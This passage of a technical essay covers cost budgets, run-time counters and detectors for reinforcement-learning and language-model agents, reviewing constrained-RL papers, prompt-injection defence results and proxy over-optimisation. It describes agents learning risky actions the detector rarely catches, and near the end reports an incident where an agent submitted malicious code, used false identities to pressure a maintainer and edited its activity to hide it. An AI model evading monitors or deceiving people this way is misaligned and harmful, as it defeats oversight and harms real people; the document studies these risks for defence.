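| Hopper | 877 at 1.0 | 1,164 at 97 | 1,016 at 179.8 |

OQ-SAC stayed within the cost limit in every run on three of the robots and in four of five runs on Walker2d. Its quantile-based penalty and its bias towards uncertain actions don't seem to be the reason. When Tetteh and Fleming removed either one, the agents still met the limit on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and their average returns on Hopper were higher. All versions used a fixed penalty chosen separately for each robot. The full method's worst cases were acceptable because its agents hardly ever broke the speed limit, and its average cost was between 0 and 2.4.

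The comparison with WCSAC is not entirely fair, because WCSAC used the bell-curve critic and a fixed penalty of 5 for all four robots, while OQ-SAC used penalties between 20 and 30. The original WCSAC adjusts its penalty during training.

Lowering the training budget also worked. With a budget of 10, SAC had a worst-10% average of 0 on HalfCheetah, and with a budget of 5 it did the same on Hopper. PPO succeeded on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. These were single runs, and the SAC agent on HalfCheetah had a return of only 1,693. Still, the results make this repair worth trying first, since it requires changing only one number.

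### When the worst cases can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that an agent must often produce episodes that are both safe and successful. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of those on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had returns near zero. On PointButton1, some safe episodes were successful, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

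The share of episodes that must stay within budget depends on how much the over-budget episodes cost. If each over-budget episode costs 250 and all the others cost nothing, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes exceeds 25 once more than 1% of episodes are over budget.

They examined the explanation by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst 10% |
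|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The cost of the worst cases rose with the number of hazards, except in the run with two hazards. That run also shows why the share of episodes over budget is not enough on its own. Its agent had the most episodes within budget, but the cost of its worst 10% of episodes was almost three times as high as with one hazard.

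All five runs used the same penalty on cost. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were already both safe and successful, so a higher penalty might have brought the worst cases within budget. The comparison therefore shows how the difficulty changes at that penalty, but not where control becomes impossible.

Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge other limits. Most results come from three training runs, the 38 runs with the four families of repairs used one seed per setting, and each run's worst-10% figure uses only ten episodes. The environments where some method controlled the worst cases all involved a speed limit, while those where none did all involved navigation. These two groups differ in many ways, so the frequency of safe and successful episodes may not explain why the results differed.

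### Navigation results that point the other way

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) got much better results on PointGoal1 in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents per method for 5 million steps, with episodes of 400 steps and a cost budget of 10. SAC with a limit on the average cost had a return of 35.1, but its worst 25% of episodes had an average cost of 31.0. Their method, ORAC, lowered that cost to 10.0 and still had a return of 32.8. WCSAC did almost as well, with a return of 32.1 and an average cost of 10.6 in the worst 25%. On the harder PointButton1, neither ORAC nor WCSAC fully met the limit on the worst 25%, but both reduced the average cost of those episodes from 36.1 to less than 13.

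These results strongly suggest that bad worst cases are avoidable in navigation. They don't refute Tetteh and Fleming's measurements, though, because the worst 25% is a milder test than the worst 10%. If the worst 25% averages 10.0, the worst 10% could still average 25, two and a half times the budget. The episodes were also shorter, and training was five times as long.

Lee and colleagues report an even better result on PointGoal1 after 10 million steps, with zero cost and a return of 13.6, compared with 21.9 for an unconstrained agent. As explained earlier, their limit amounts to a lower budget for average cost, so this suggests that lower internal budgets can help in navigation too. But the result covers only ten episodes, so the true breach rate could still be as high as 26%.

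McCarthy and colleagues also show how a strict limit can stop an agent from learning a safe method. In a small maze, the short path costs 2, or 20 when a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which meets a limit of 5 on the average cost. A limit of 5 on the cost in the worst 5% of episodes allows only the long path. SAC always took the short path. WCSAC learned the long path in six of ten runs and got stuck before reaching the goal in the other four, apparently because it overestimated the cost of a path it had rarely tried. When the guard appeared in 10% of episodes, WCSAC succeeded in only three runs.

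ORAC trains several critics and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. While collecting experience, it assumes that uncertain actions may have higher rewards and lower costs than the average prediction. It found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight with the rarer one. The method is meant to make the final policy safe but gives no guarantee during training, so an agent with access to real servers should explore this way only in an isolated copy of them.

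Some bad cases come from events that the agent can't prevent. McCarthy and colleagues tested such a case in a simulated building where power cuts occur at random and the agent can prepare by charging a battery. The cost measures how far the temperature strays from the desired level, and the average monthly cost over the worst 5% of months must not exceed 720. ORAC lowered that average from 861 to 703, but this protection reduced the reward for saving electricity from −606 to −1,299.

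### Checking a software agent before trying a repair

None of these experiments involved an agent that uses software tools. The sample sizes still apply to such an agent if its test tasks are independent, but the success rates of the repairs do not. The maintenance agent should be an easy case because its careful method is always available and triggers no flags. An agent whose users often ask for bulk deletions may have no safe way to do its job.

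Developers can find out which case they have before training a repair. They run the current agent many times on each kind of task and calculate the share of attempts that succeed and stay within the limit. If this share is high, a lower internal budget may be enough. If it is low but above zero, training needs more examples of such attempts, for instance from people who demonstrate the careful method. If no attempt succeeds within the limit, the developers should themselves look for a safe way to do the task. If they can't find one, they have to change the tools, revise the limit or keep that kind of task away from the agent.

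## Enforcing the count while the agent is working

Training and testing can make it unlikely that an agent takes many flagged actions in one task, but they can't rule it out. A counter outside the model can. It is an ordinary program that sits between the agent and its tools and handles every action in the same way:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the program holds it back.
2. The detector checks the action and gives it a cost.
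3. The program compares this cost with what is left of the task's budget.
4. If the cost fits, the program subtracts it and then runs the action.
5. If the cost doesn't fit, the program blocks the action. It can then run a safer substitute, ask the agent for another proposal, ask a person, or end the task.

The subtraction has to come before the action runs. Otherwise two sub-agents running at once could both see one unit left and both use it. Because blocked actions don't use up any of the budget under these rules, developers also need a separate cap on attempts, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode.

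The limit then holds for any policy, even one that never trained under a budget, as long as every action goes through the program and the program can calculate the action's cost beforehand. This cost is difficult to calculate for a script whose effects depend on the files it finds. The counter also can't limit risky actions that the detector misses.

### Why the agent has to train for the counter

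Suppose the company puts a counter with a limit of 1 on the maintenance agent, which uses the fast method in a third of its tasks. In those tasks, the counter allows the first flagged action but ends the task when the agent tries to take a second, leaving the live system half changed. If an unfinished task earns nothing, the average reward falls from 0.7 to 0.4, below the 0.6 that the careful method would earn. The average number of flagged actions per task also falls, from 1 to a third. An agent that always used the fast method would take exactly one flagged action per task and finish no tasks.

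If the same rule applies in training, the fast method also earns nothing there, and the agent learns to use the careful method every time. With a limit of 3, as shown earlier, it could keep mixing the two methods. So either the limit has to be high enough for the agent to finish the fast method, or training has to steer the agent away from that method.

The case for having the counter cut off training runs is less clear. Lamb and colleagues set budgets on turns, tokens and calls, and compared ending each run at the limit with letting it continue but giving it no reward if it went over. Across eight experiments, the version with the cut-off averaged 7.6 percentage points below the best method on success within budget, and the version without it averaged 3.3 points below. A cut-off removes the actions past the limit from training, and the agent could otherwise learn to avoid them. Letting runs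 continue takes more computing, but the extra flagged actions do no damage in an isolated copy of the company's systems. The final test should have the counter switched on, since that is how the agent will work.

### Giving the agent its remaining budget

An agent can plan around a limit only if it knows how much of it is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining share of the budget, z, to the information the policy receives. In their experiments it starts at 1, and each step lowers it:

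new z = old z − cost of the step / d

While z is zero or more, the agent receives its usual reward. Once z is below zero, it receives a fixed penalty of −n at every step instead. With a limit of 3, z goes from 1 to 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a fourth flagged action triggers the penalty. If the maintenance agent has already used one flagged action to diagnose a fault, it can see that the fast method would exceed the limit and switch to the careful one.

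The method changes the environment, not the learning algorithm, so developers can add it to almost any existing training program. It also needs no multiplier. Sootla and colleagues prove that, for any finite penalty, the best policy depends only on the current state and the remaining budget. Their proof assumes bounded costs, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary smoothly.

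The guarantee for single tasks is stronger but applies only to an infinite penalty. If some policy can avoid that penalty, the best policy stays within the limit with probability 1. No policy can avoid it if the job sometimes requires more flagged actions than the limit allows. Actual training has to use a finite penalty, n. The best achievable result approaches that of the infinite penalty as n grows, but the theorem doesn't establish how large n must be, and a neural network may not find the best policy.

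Suppose a method earns 0.3 more than the careful one but goes over the limit in one task out of a hundred. The total penalty in that task must exceed 30 to make the method unattractive. If it goes over in one task out of a million, the penalty must exceed 300,000. Penalties this large cause trouble in training. In a task where a robot balances a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over the limit, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced new outliers. Sootla and colleagues attribute the outliers to numerical problems, because the ordinary task scores lay between 0 and 1.

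They trained each method five times and tested every policy on 100 runs. When a pendulum had to swing up from rest, all 500 runs with their method stayed within the limit, while CPO and methods with a multiplier sometimes exceeded it. By the formula used earlier for tests without a breach, the true breach rate could still plausibly be 0.6%. On the more complicated Safety Gym robots, a few runs exceeded the limit, and some others stayed within it by neglecting the task. In the later navigation tests by Tetteh and Fleming, showing the agent its remaining budget didn't bring the worst cases under control.

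Without z in the policy's input, the agent on the double pendulum task stayed far below the limit and performed much worse, apparently because it couldn't tell how much of the budget was left. Removing z hardly mattered on the swing-up task, where all test runs began near the same position and so had about the same budget left at any given moment.

Because the limit is the starting value of the budget, developers can change it without retraining. Policies trained with a limit of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those limits, though some runs went over the limit. Training with random limits between 5 and 100 made overruns rarer. The method doesn't limit flagged actions during training, and Sootla and colleagues didn't test it with several budgets at once.

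A counter complements a policy whose input includes its remaining budget. The policy learns to finish its work within the limit, and the counter stops it in the rare cases when it would go over.

### Dividing the budget among the remaining steps

A counter that checks only the running total allows the agent to use the whole budget in its first few steps. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* spreads the budget over the task with a method called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS). Before each action, it calculates

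threshold = remaining budget / remaining steps

and lowers the result further when conditions look risky, such as in dense traffic. If the proposed action costs more than the threshold, CPSS runs a safer fallback action instead.

With a budget of 1 and 100 steps to go, the threshold is 0.01. A threshold like this makes sense for graded costs, such as an estimated probability of harm. It doesn't work for a plain count, because each flagged action has a cost of 1, which is within the threshold only when the number of steps left is no greater than the remaining budget. With a budget of 3 and a 40-step task, CPSS would block every flagged action until the last three steps.

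Under the paper's formula, the part of the threshold that depends on the budget can't fall as long as every action stays within the threshold, although the paper describes the threshold as tightening when costs accumulate. An action whose cost equals the threshold leaves the average allowance for the remaining steps unchanged, and a lower-cost action raises it. If the first 90 of 100 steps have zero cost, the threshold for the next step is 0.1, ten times its starting value. If the next nine steps also have zero cost, the threshold for the last step is 1. Developers who use the method should therefore put a fixed ceiling on the threshold, so that a long run of low-cost actions doesn't allow the agent to take a serious risk.

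The total stays within the budget if a fallback below the threshold always exists, the cost estimates are accurate and the thresholds add up to no more than the budget. The calculation also requires the number of remaining steps, which is rarely known for a software agent and which the agent can often change.

In four simulated driving environments, adding the CPSS shield to a trained policy reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. This is good evidence that filtering actions helped. But the comparison didn't include a shield with a fixed threshold, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from tracking the budget.

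### Estimating how bad the next action could be

The cost of an action sometimes depends on what happens when it runs. TAS, the system in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), estimates the possible costs in advance and compares the worst of them with the remaining budget. It works with existing language-model agents without retraining them.

TAS first scores each tool call with rules. The rules assign the call to one of four risk levels, with base costs of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12, and multiply the base cost by factors for features such as irreversible effects, outside recipients and personal data. A second language model then assesses the call in context, and TAS combines the two scores. The budget for the whole task is 20.

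By the rules alone, a simple search scores 0.4, a deletion 13.2, and an email to an outside address at least 39, almost twice the whole budget. The budget would allow only one deletion. Fifty harmless searches would also use it up, which would be a problem for agents that work for hundreds of steps. The second score changes these figures, but developers should check how much of the budget ordinary work uses before they adopt such a scale.

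For each proposed action, TAS generates 200 possible outputs, calculates their costs and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. If this average is below the remaining budget, the action runs. If the two are equal, the action runs and then the task ends. If the average is higher, TAS rejects the action and requests another. After several failed attempts (for example, three), it returns a fixed safe response and ends the task.

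This check covers only the next action. If the maintenance agent starts the fast method, TAS can approve the first deletion without accounting for the two further flagged actions the method needs.

The main tests measured how often attackers could make an agent follow their instructions. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks on agents built on four language models.

| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | TAS |
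|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the user's prompt | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Instructions hidden in tool results | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Planted trigger that changes the agent's plan | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

When not under attack, agents with TAS completed 63.6% of their tasks, compared with 61.8% for undefended agents. TAS used 2.34 times as much compute, mostly because of the sampling.

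These results are limited evidence about an agent that chooses a risky shortcut when no attacker is involved. The rules check for outside recipients and secrets, which are typical of injected instructions, but a careless change to a live server may involve neither. Agent-SafetyBench is more relevant because it covers a broader range of unsafe behaviour. On that benchmark, TAS raised the safety score of an agent built on GPT-5.2 from 0.63 to 0.91, while the best competing defence reached 0.81.

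It is harder to tell which part of TAS is responsible. When Pan and colleagues replaced the worst-case average with an ordinary average, attacks through the prompt succeeded against GPT-4o in 72% of cases instead of 40%. This fits their argument that averages hide rare, serious risks. But attacks succeeded in 73% of cases against a version without the budget check, compared with 56% when there was no defence. Removing the weights from the worst-case average also raised the success rate from 40% to 68%, although by their formula the largest weight is only about 5% higher than the smallest. The variants probably differed in other ways too.

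Pan and colleagues report that TAS wrongly flagged 36.68% of harmless cases on AgentDojo, another benchmark. But for every method in that comparison, including no defence, the reported false-alarm rate is exactly 100% minus the task success rate, so it seems to count all unfinished tasks, whatever the reason they failed.

### Checking whether the whole job fits

A counter can avoid half-finished work by looking at the rest of the plan before it allows the first costly step. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, do this for tools that charge money. When the agent proposes a call, their method, INTENT, uses a trained model to simulate the rest of the task as if every call gave the agent what it wanted. This reveals the agent's current plan. INTENT then estimates the total cost as

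sum over planned calls of (price / chance that the call works)

Dividing a call's cost by its chance of success allows for retries. A call that costs 10 and works half the time needs two attempts on average, so INTENT counts it as 20. The agent may go ahead if the next call fits the remaining budget and so does the estimated total multiplied by a caution factor. Otherwise it receives the simulated plan with the chances of success and has to plan again.

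Liu and colleagues tested this on 765 tasks, with a budget of 50 per task and random prices between 5 and 50 per call. Each cell gives the share of tasks within budget, then the share solved.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees prices and its spending | 67.2%, 30.9% | 87.6%, 48.5% |
| Search that drops steps leading over budget | 100%, 44.9% | 100%, 57.2% |
| One random simulation of the rest | 100%, 58.9% | 100%, 71.4% |
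| INTENT | 100%, 63.8% | 100%, 76.0% |

The budget therefore had to be enforced, not just shown to the agent. Most of INTENT's advantage over the simple search came from looking ahead, and adjusting for retries added about five points. INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as an agent without budget control on the first model and 2.4 times as many on the second.

The same check would help the maintenance agent. With a limit of 1, the counter would detect three flagged actions in the plan for the fast method and reject the first one before anything changed on the live system. The agent could then use the careful method and finish the job.

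Flagged actions are harder to forecast than prices, though. In these tests the price of each call was known in advance, and running out of money meant only that a question went unanswered. The estimate is also an average, so an unlucky agent can still use up its budget partway through a job. For work that is dangerous to interrupt, developers should use a higher caution factor or reserve enough budget for the whole operation before it begins.

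### Stopping when little budget is left

When the remaining budget can't cover the next part of the job, the agent should ideally stop by itself at a safe point. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested how well language-model agents can do this. They gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools and vague instructions. For example, one task was to send all of a user's bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

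Telling the agents that they could quit raised their safety scores by 0.17 on average. Specifying situations in which they had to quit, such as when they couldn't rule out harm from any available action, raised the scores by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and its safety score fell slightly.

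The tasks were designed to be ambiguous and risky, so quitting was often the right choice. On routine work, it could reduce helpfulness more. Bonagiri and colleagues also tied quitting to risk and missing information, not to a low budget. A reasonable adaptation is to tell the agent to stop before any operation that would exceed the remaining budget and report what it has done so far. Nobody appears to have tested this version, and the results for Llama suggest that some models would not follow the instruction, so the counter still has to enforce the limit.

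Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. If it has switched off an old database but hasn't started the new one, ending the task leaves the service down. CPSS assumes that a safe fallback always exists, and the fixed response in TAS ends the task without undoing earlier steps. For a software agent, developers have to create the fallback. They can group actions that belong together and set the counter to allow either the whole group or none of it. They can also require a tested way to undo each group before any of its actions run.

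Undoing a change may also require flagged actions, since restoring a backup overwrites live data. A counter at its limit would block the repair. A small separate allowance for approved recovery steps solves this, but it should cover only specific commands on specific systems, or the agent could use it for ordinary work. If no recovery step is available, the system should pause the task and alert a person, with a list of what the agent has changed and what remains. When nobody is available to respond quickly, the agent shouldn't start an operation that would be unsafe to leave paused.

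### Budgets that start again

TAS, INTENT and CPSS all give each task a fresh budget, which is fine when tasks are separate. But if the limit is 3 and a user starts the same job ten times, the agent can take 30 flagged actions on the same system without exceeding its budget. An agent that can open new sessions can reset its budget without the user.

Developers should therefore store the balance with the job, outside the agent's reach, and carry it over when a session ends or crashes. Sub-agents should draw on the same balance. If several work in parallel, the counter can reserve part of the budget for each and take back what they don't use.

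Two jobs that look unrelated can affect the same server. A second counter for each important system, with a daily limit across all agents and users, counts their flagged actions together. It also limits the damage when a faulty update makes every session repeat the same mistake. The daily limit must also allow for unfinished work, because one busy user could exhaust it while someone else's job is halfway through.

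### Leftover budget as permission

An agent gains nothing by staying below a ceiling, so one with two flagged actions to spare may take a risky shortcut that saves only a little effort.

Experiments with other kinds of budget suggest that a stated allowance can influence how much an agent uses. Lamb and colleagues found that agents trained under budgets generally used more turns and tokens when they had a larger allowance, most clearly on hard tasks. The number of calls to outside programs depended mostly on task difficulty and changed little with the allowance. Users often want an agent to use more tokens when more are available, but each extra flagged action adds risk.

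With three of the methods, agents also made more calls per turn when the budget was tighter. They made around 1.9 with a budget of 10 turns, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The prompt encouraged agents to combine calls, but agents trained only on task success got the same prompt and made about one call per turn. This supports the earlier concern that a limit on flagged commands favours bulk commands.

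Penalising every flagged action slightly during training, even below the limit, gives the agent a reason to take fewer of them. This may not reduce performance much. In Lamb and colleagues' comparison, a method that penalised use from the first unit came within 3.8 percentage points of the best success rate on average, compared with 3.3 for the method that only withheld the reward when a run exceeded the limit. At run time, passing the counter's check should mean only that the budget isn't exhausted. An action that needs a person's permission still needs it even if none of the budget has been used.

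## When the budget is met and harm is not limited

An agent can stay within its budget in training, in testing and under a run-time counter, and still do more harm than its developers expected. The detector supplies the count at all three stages, and the detector doesn't measure harm. Its count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. The two are linked by

harm per task = flags per task × harm per flag

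where harm per flag is all the harm the agent does, including through actions the detector misses, divided by the number of flags. A budget limits the number of flags. Training can change the harm per flag, and so can a new tool or a new customer. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with a learned model of their environment, makes a similar point about costs that such a model predicts. Meeting the limit doesn't prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly, or that the cost covered every relevant harm.

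### Missed actions and false alarms

A detector's recall is the share of risky actions that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Together they determine the count:

flags = recall × risky actions + false-alarm rate × harmless actions

If a detector has a recall of 0.8 and raises no false alarms, one flag per task means 1.25 risky actions per task. Developers who know the recall can allow for the missed actions when they set the budget.

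False alarms have the opposite effect, making the limit stricter than it looks. If the agent also takes 40 harmless actions per task and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, false alarms use up 0.4 of a budget of 1. If the detector catches 80% of risky actions, the remaining 0.6 leaves room for 0.75 of them per task. But the agent may learn to do without the harmless actions that set off the detector. Its risky actions can then rise from 0.75 to 1.25 per task while the number of flagged actions stays at 1.

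### A shift towards actions the detector rarely catches

Recall is an average over many kinds of action, so it depends on what the agent does. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the risky actions that the agent takes before training, but only 20% of another kind. If the agent switches entirely to that other kind, one flag per task corresponds to an average of five risky actions instead of 1.25. An agent trained against a detector may therefore trigger fewer flags without behaving any better.

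The multiplier adds to this pressure. When it is 0.1, avoiding a flag is worth 0.1 of reward to the maintenance agent, whether the agent avoids the risky action or only its detection. Suppose a variant of its fast method includes the same three risky actions, but the detector catches only 20% of them. The variant averages 0.6 flags per task, which is within the budget of 1, so the agent can use it every time. Its reward then rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and its flags fall from 1 to 0.6 per task, while its risky actions rise from one to three per task.

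This looks like a complete success on the training curves. The multiplier drops to zero because the agent is under budget. If the multiplier falls just as the return jumps, developers should read some transcripts before concluding that the agent has found a better way to work.

### One action can outweigh all the others

Suppose that of 10,000 flagged actions, one does $1,000,000 of damage and the others do $1 each. The total is $1,009,999, and 99% of it comes from the one action. If training halves the number of flagged actions by removing 5,000 of the $1 actions, total damage falls by only 0.5%, and the average damage per flagged action roughly doubles, from $101 to $201.

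If all flagged actions have the same cost, training first removes those that contribute least to the reward, which are not necessarily the most harmful. Altering a live database may save the agent an hour of work, while deleting a temporary file saves it almost no time, so the agent gives up deleting temporary files first.

Developers can also easily underestimate the damage when they examine only a sample. If they check 1,000 of these flagged actions, there is a 90% chance that the expensive one isn't among them, in which case they will conclude that a flagged action costs $1.

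### Steps that are harmless on their own

The maintenance agent might switch off automatic backups to speed up a migration, delete old backups to free disk space, and then change the structure of a live database. Administrators do each of these things routinely, but in that order they leave the company with no backup to restore if the last step fails. A detector that checks one command at a time may flag only the database change, so the task uses one unit of its budget, the same as a database change with full backups in place.

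Writing a rule for every dangerous combination is impractical, since a task with 40 actions contains 780 pairs, not counting longer sequences. The detector therefore has to consider earlier steps when it assesses a new one. Pan and colleagues criticise existing safeguards for agents because many check each step separately, without accounting for how risk passes from one step to the next. Their own scoring uses the context of the task, which helps within a task but not when the steps are spread over several sessions or agents.

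### Conditions that change after training

The link between flags and harm can also weaken when the agent stays the same. Suppose the company replaces its database software, and the detector's recall on the new commands is 0.6 instead of 0.8. If the agent still takes 1.25 risky actions per task, its count falls from 1 to 0.75, which would make it look safer.

The damage done by the same number of flagged actions can change. Deleting data from a server may do no harm while the server stores test data, but a great deal of harm once the company has moved its payment records there. This changes q, the probability that a flagged action leads to an incident, in the earlier budget formula d = H / (N × q). If q rises from 0.002 to 0.02, an agent that exactly meets its old budget causes ten times as many incidents as the company agreed to accept.

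### Costs that a model has learned

When the cost comes from a trained model instead of fixed rules, the model can rank every task correctly and still get the average cost badly wrong. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study cost models trained on people's comparisons of pairs of tasks and on labels marking each task as safe or unsafe. Real costs often have a long tail because one failure sets off others. A robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger a moment later. Comparisons show which task was worse but not by how much, and the usual model tends to produce a symmetric spread of costs rather than a long-tailed one.

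Suppose nine tasks have a true cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 100, for an average of 10. A model that scores the nine tasks at 0 and the tenth at 10 ranks them correctly, but its average score is only 1. If the limit is 5, the agent appears to be well within budget, although its true average cost is twice the limit.

Their remedy is to train the cost model to put unsafe tasks some distance above the threshold instead of just past it. They prove that this raises the estimated costs of unsafe tasks, but not that the estimates end up at the right level, so developers would still have to compare them with known costs.

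### What happens when training pushes on a proxy

Most measurements of how proxies fail under optimisation concern rewards, and the best known come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true goal. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of replies that the large model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and scored its replies with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept improving.

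They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. The true score then followed

d × (α − β × d)

where d, in this formula only, is the distance from the original model (the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the model is no better than when it started. Under reinforcement learning, the curve has log d in place of the last d, so the decline is more gradual.

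Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then half of every apparent gain is real and the true score never falls. A fall requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as training moves the model towards unfamiliar behaviour. This suggests that a detector's error rate on ordinary behaviour before training poorly predicts its error rate afterwards.

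Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the original model acted much like stopping training early, and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from that model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found over-optimisation in methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. Correcting for reply length, an obvious feature for such training to exploit, didn't remove it.

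More recent work asks how much the proxy's training data can support. In the model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest possible gain in true reward grows with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Beyond K of roughly log M, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to work with. Logarithms grow slowly, so in the simplest case going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true goal and up to 300,000 comparisons. If detectors behave similarly, labelling more examples will help, but it won't make up for much harder training. Nobody in the work covered here has tested that for a count of flagged actions.

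The result closest to the cost-budget case involves a safety filter as well as a reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that draws N outputs, discards those that fail a learned safety filter and returns the highest-scoring one remaining. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe output, the system returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with N = 100, and at least 99% of the time with N = 500. This can happen even when the filter's average error is tiny, because choosing the highest-scoring output selects for the filter's remaining errors.

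The harm depends on whether the unsafe outputs that pass the filter score higher than the safe ones. Risky shortcuts often do, because their higher reward is what makes them tempting. Wachi and colleagues also show that limiting how strongly the selection can favour particular outputs limits the damage. If 1% of the outputs that pass are unsafe, one moderate limit keeps the final unsafe rate below about 11% for any N. The limit can't remove the original 1%, because those outputs have already passed the filter. The theorems cover selection among independent, finished outputs. Training is a different process, but it also makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so I expect its effect to be in the same direction.

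### Constraints as a partial remedy

Constraints can reduce over-optimisation. Girgis and colleagues describe earlier work by Moskovitz and colleagues, who trained language models on several reward scores at once. They set a threshold for each score and used multipliers to adjust the scores' weights during training, rather than keeping the weights fixed, to try to stop training from pushing a score past the range in which it is a good guide.

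A budget on flagged actions has some of this advantage. Once the multiplier reaches zero, the agent gains nothing by avoiding the detector, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding it for reducing flags. The protection is partial because the multiplier stays above zero whenever the budget has any effect. In the maintenance agent example, avoiding a flag still gains the agent 0.1 of reward at the solution, which is enough to make the poorly detected variant attractive.

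### When the cost function is badly chosen

The cost can be a poor training signal even when the detector makes no errors. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, where the simulator knows exactly when a robot has entered a forbidden area or touched an obstacle. The average cost fell to 0.5 when that was the limit, but when the limit was zero, neither CPO nor PPO with a multiplier eliminated violations, even after training had settled.

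They first tried the obvious repairs. Setting the limit below zero made no real difference to the method with a multiplier. CPO reached zero violations at a limit of −1, but lost a lot of reward. Adding a cost for every step towards the nearest hazard worked fairly well with the multiplier, but CPO did poorly at its task, although it stopped violating the limit. When steps away from a hazard also reduced the cost, neither method reached zero violations, because the reductions could cancel out real violations.

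So they searched automatically for an extra cost, starting with 50 tiny neural networks that each computed one from the robot's sensors. For each network, they trained one robot with CPO and one with a multiplier, and counted the real violations. They kept the best tenth of the networks and altered them slightly to produce the next generation. The winning network added a cost when the robot was close to a hazard, before any violation had occurred.

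With this extra cost, both methods reached zero violations in the original environment, in three new ones with other tasks and obstacles, and with a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot, only the method with a multiplier reached zero, because CPO never learned to do anything useful. Rewards were lower in every case. A safety margin around hazards, set by hand at three times the usual size, also eliminated violations but reduced reward more.

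The real violations came down to the limit of zero, but the total cost, including the extra part, never did. These agents therefore failed the constraint used in training, even though they were the best in the experiment at avoiding real violations, which was the measure that mattered. Whether an agent meets the constraint is not enough to judge the cost function.

For a software agent, the equivalent would be to assign a cost to steps that often precede damage, such as opening a live database with permission to change it. But the search worked because it could select cost functions using the simulator's perfect count of violations. With an imperfect detector, it would select cost functions that reduce flags, but not necessarily violations.

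### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

We can learn little about severity from a count, as an incident from July 2026 shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cyber security exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

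Nobody had trained these agents under a budget, so the incident tests the count, not the training method. The exercise as a whole would have met a limit of 0.2 unsanctioned actions per run, since the average was 19/122, or 0.16.

The gravest case was an attack on an open-source software project, to which one agent submitted malicious code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

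The average also hides a large difference between models.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 19 | 0.16 |

Mythos 5 averaged twice the limit of 0.2 actions per run, and the other models' runs brought the overall average down to 0.16. The worst 10% of runs averaged about 1.6 actions, eight times the limit. The overall average is also uncertain. The 19 actions came from only ten runs, so its typical error is at least 0.05, which is larger than the gap between the average and the limit.

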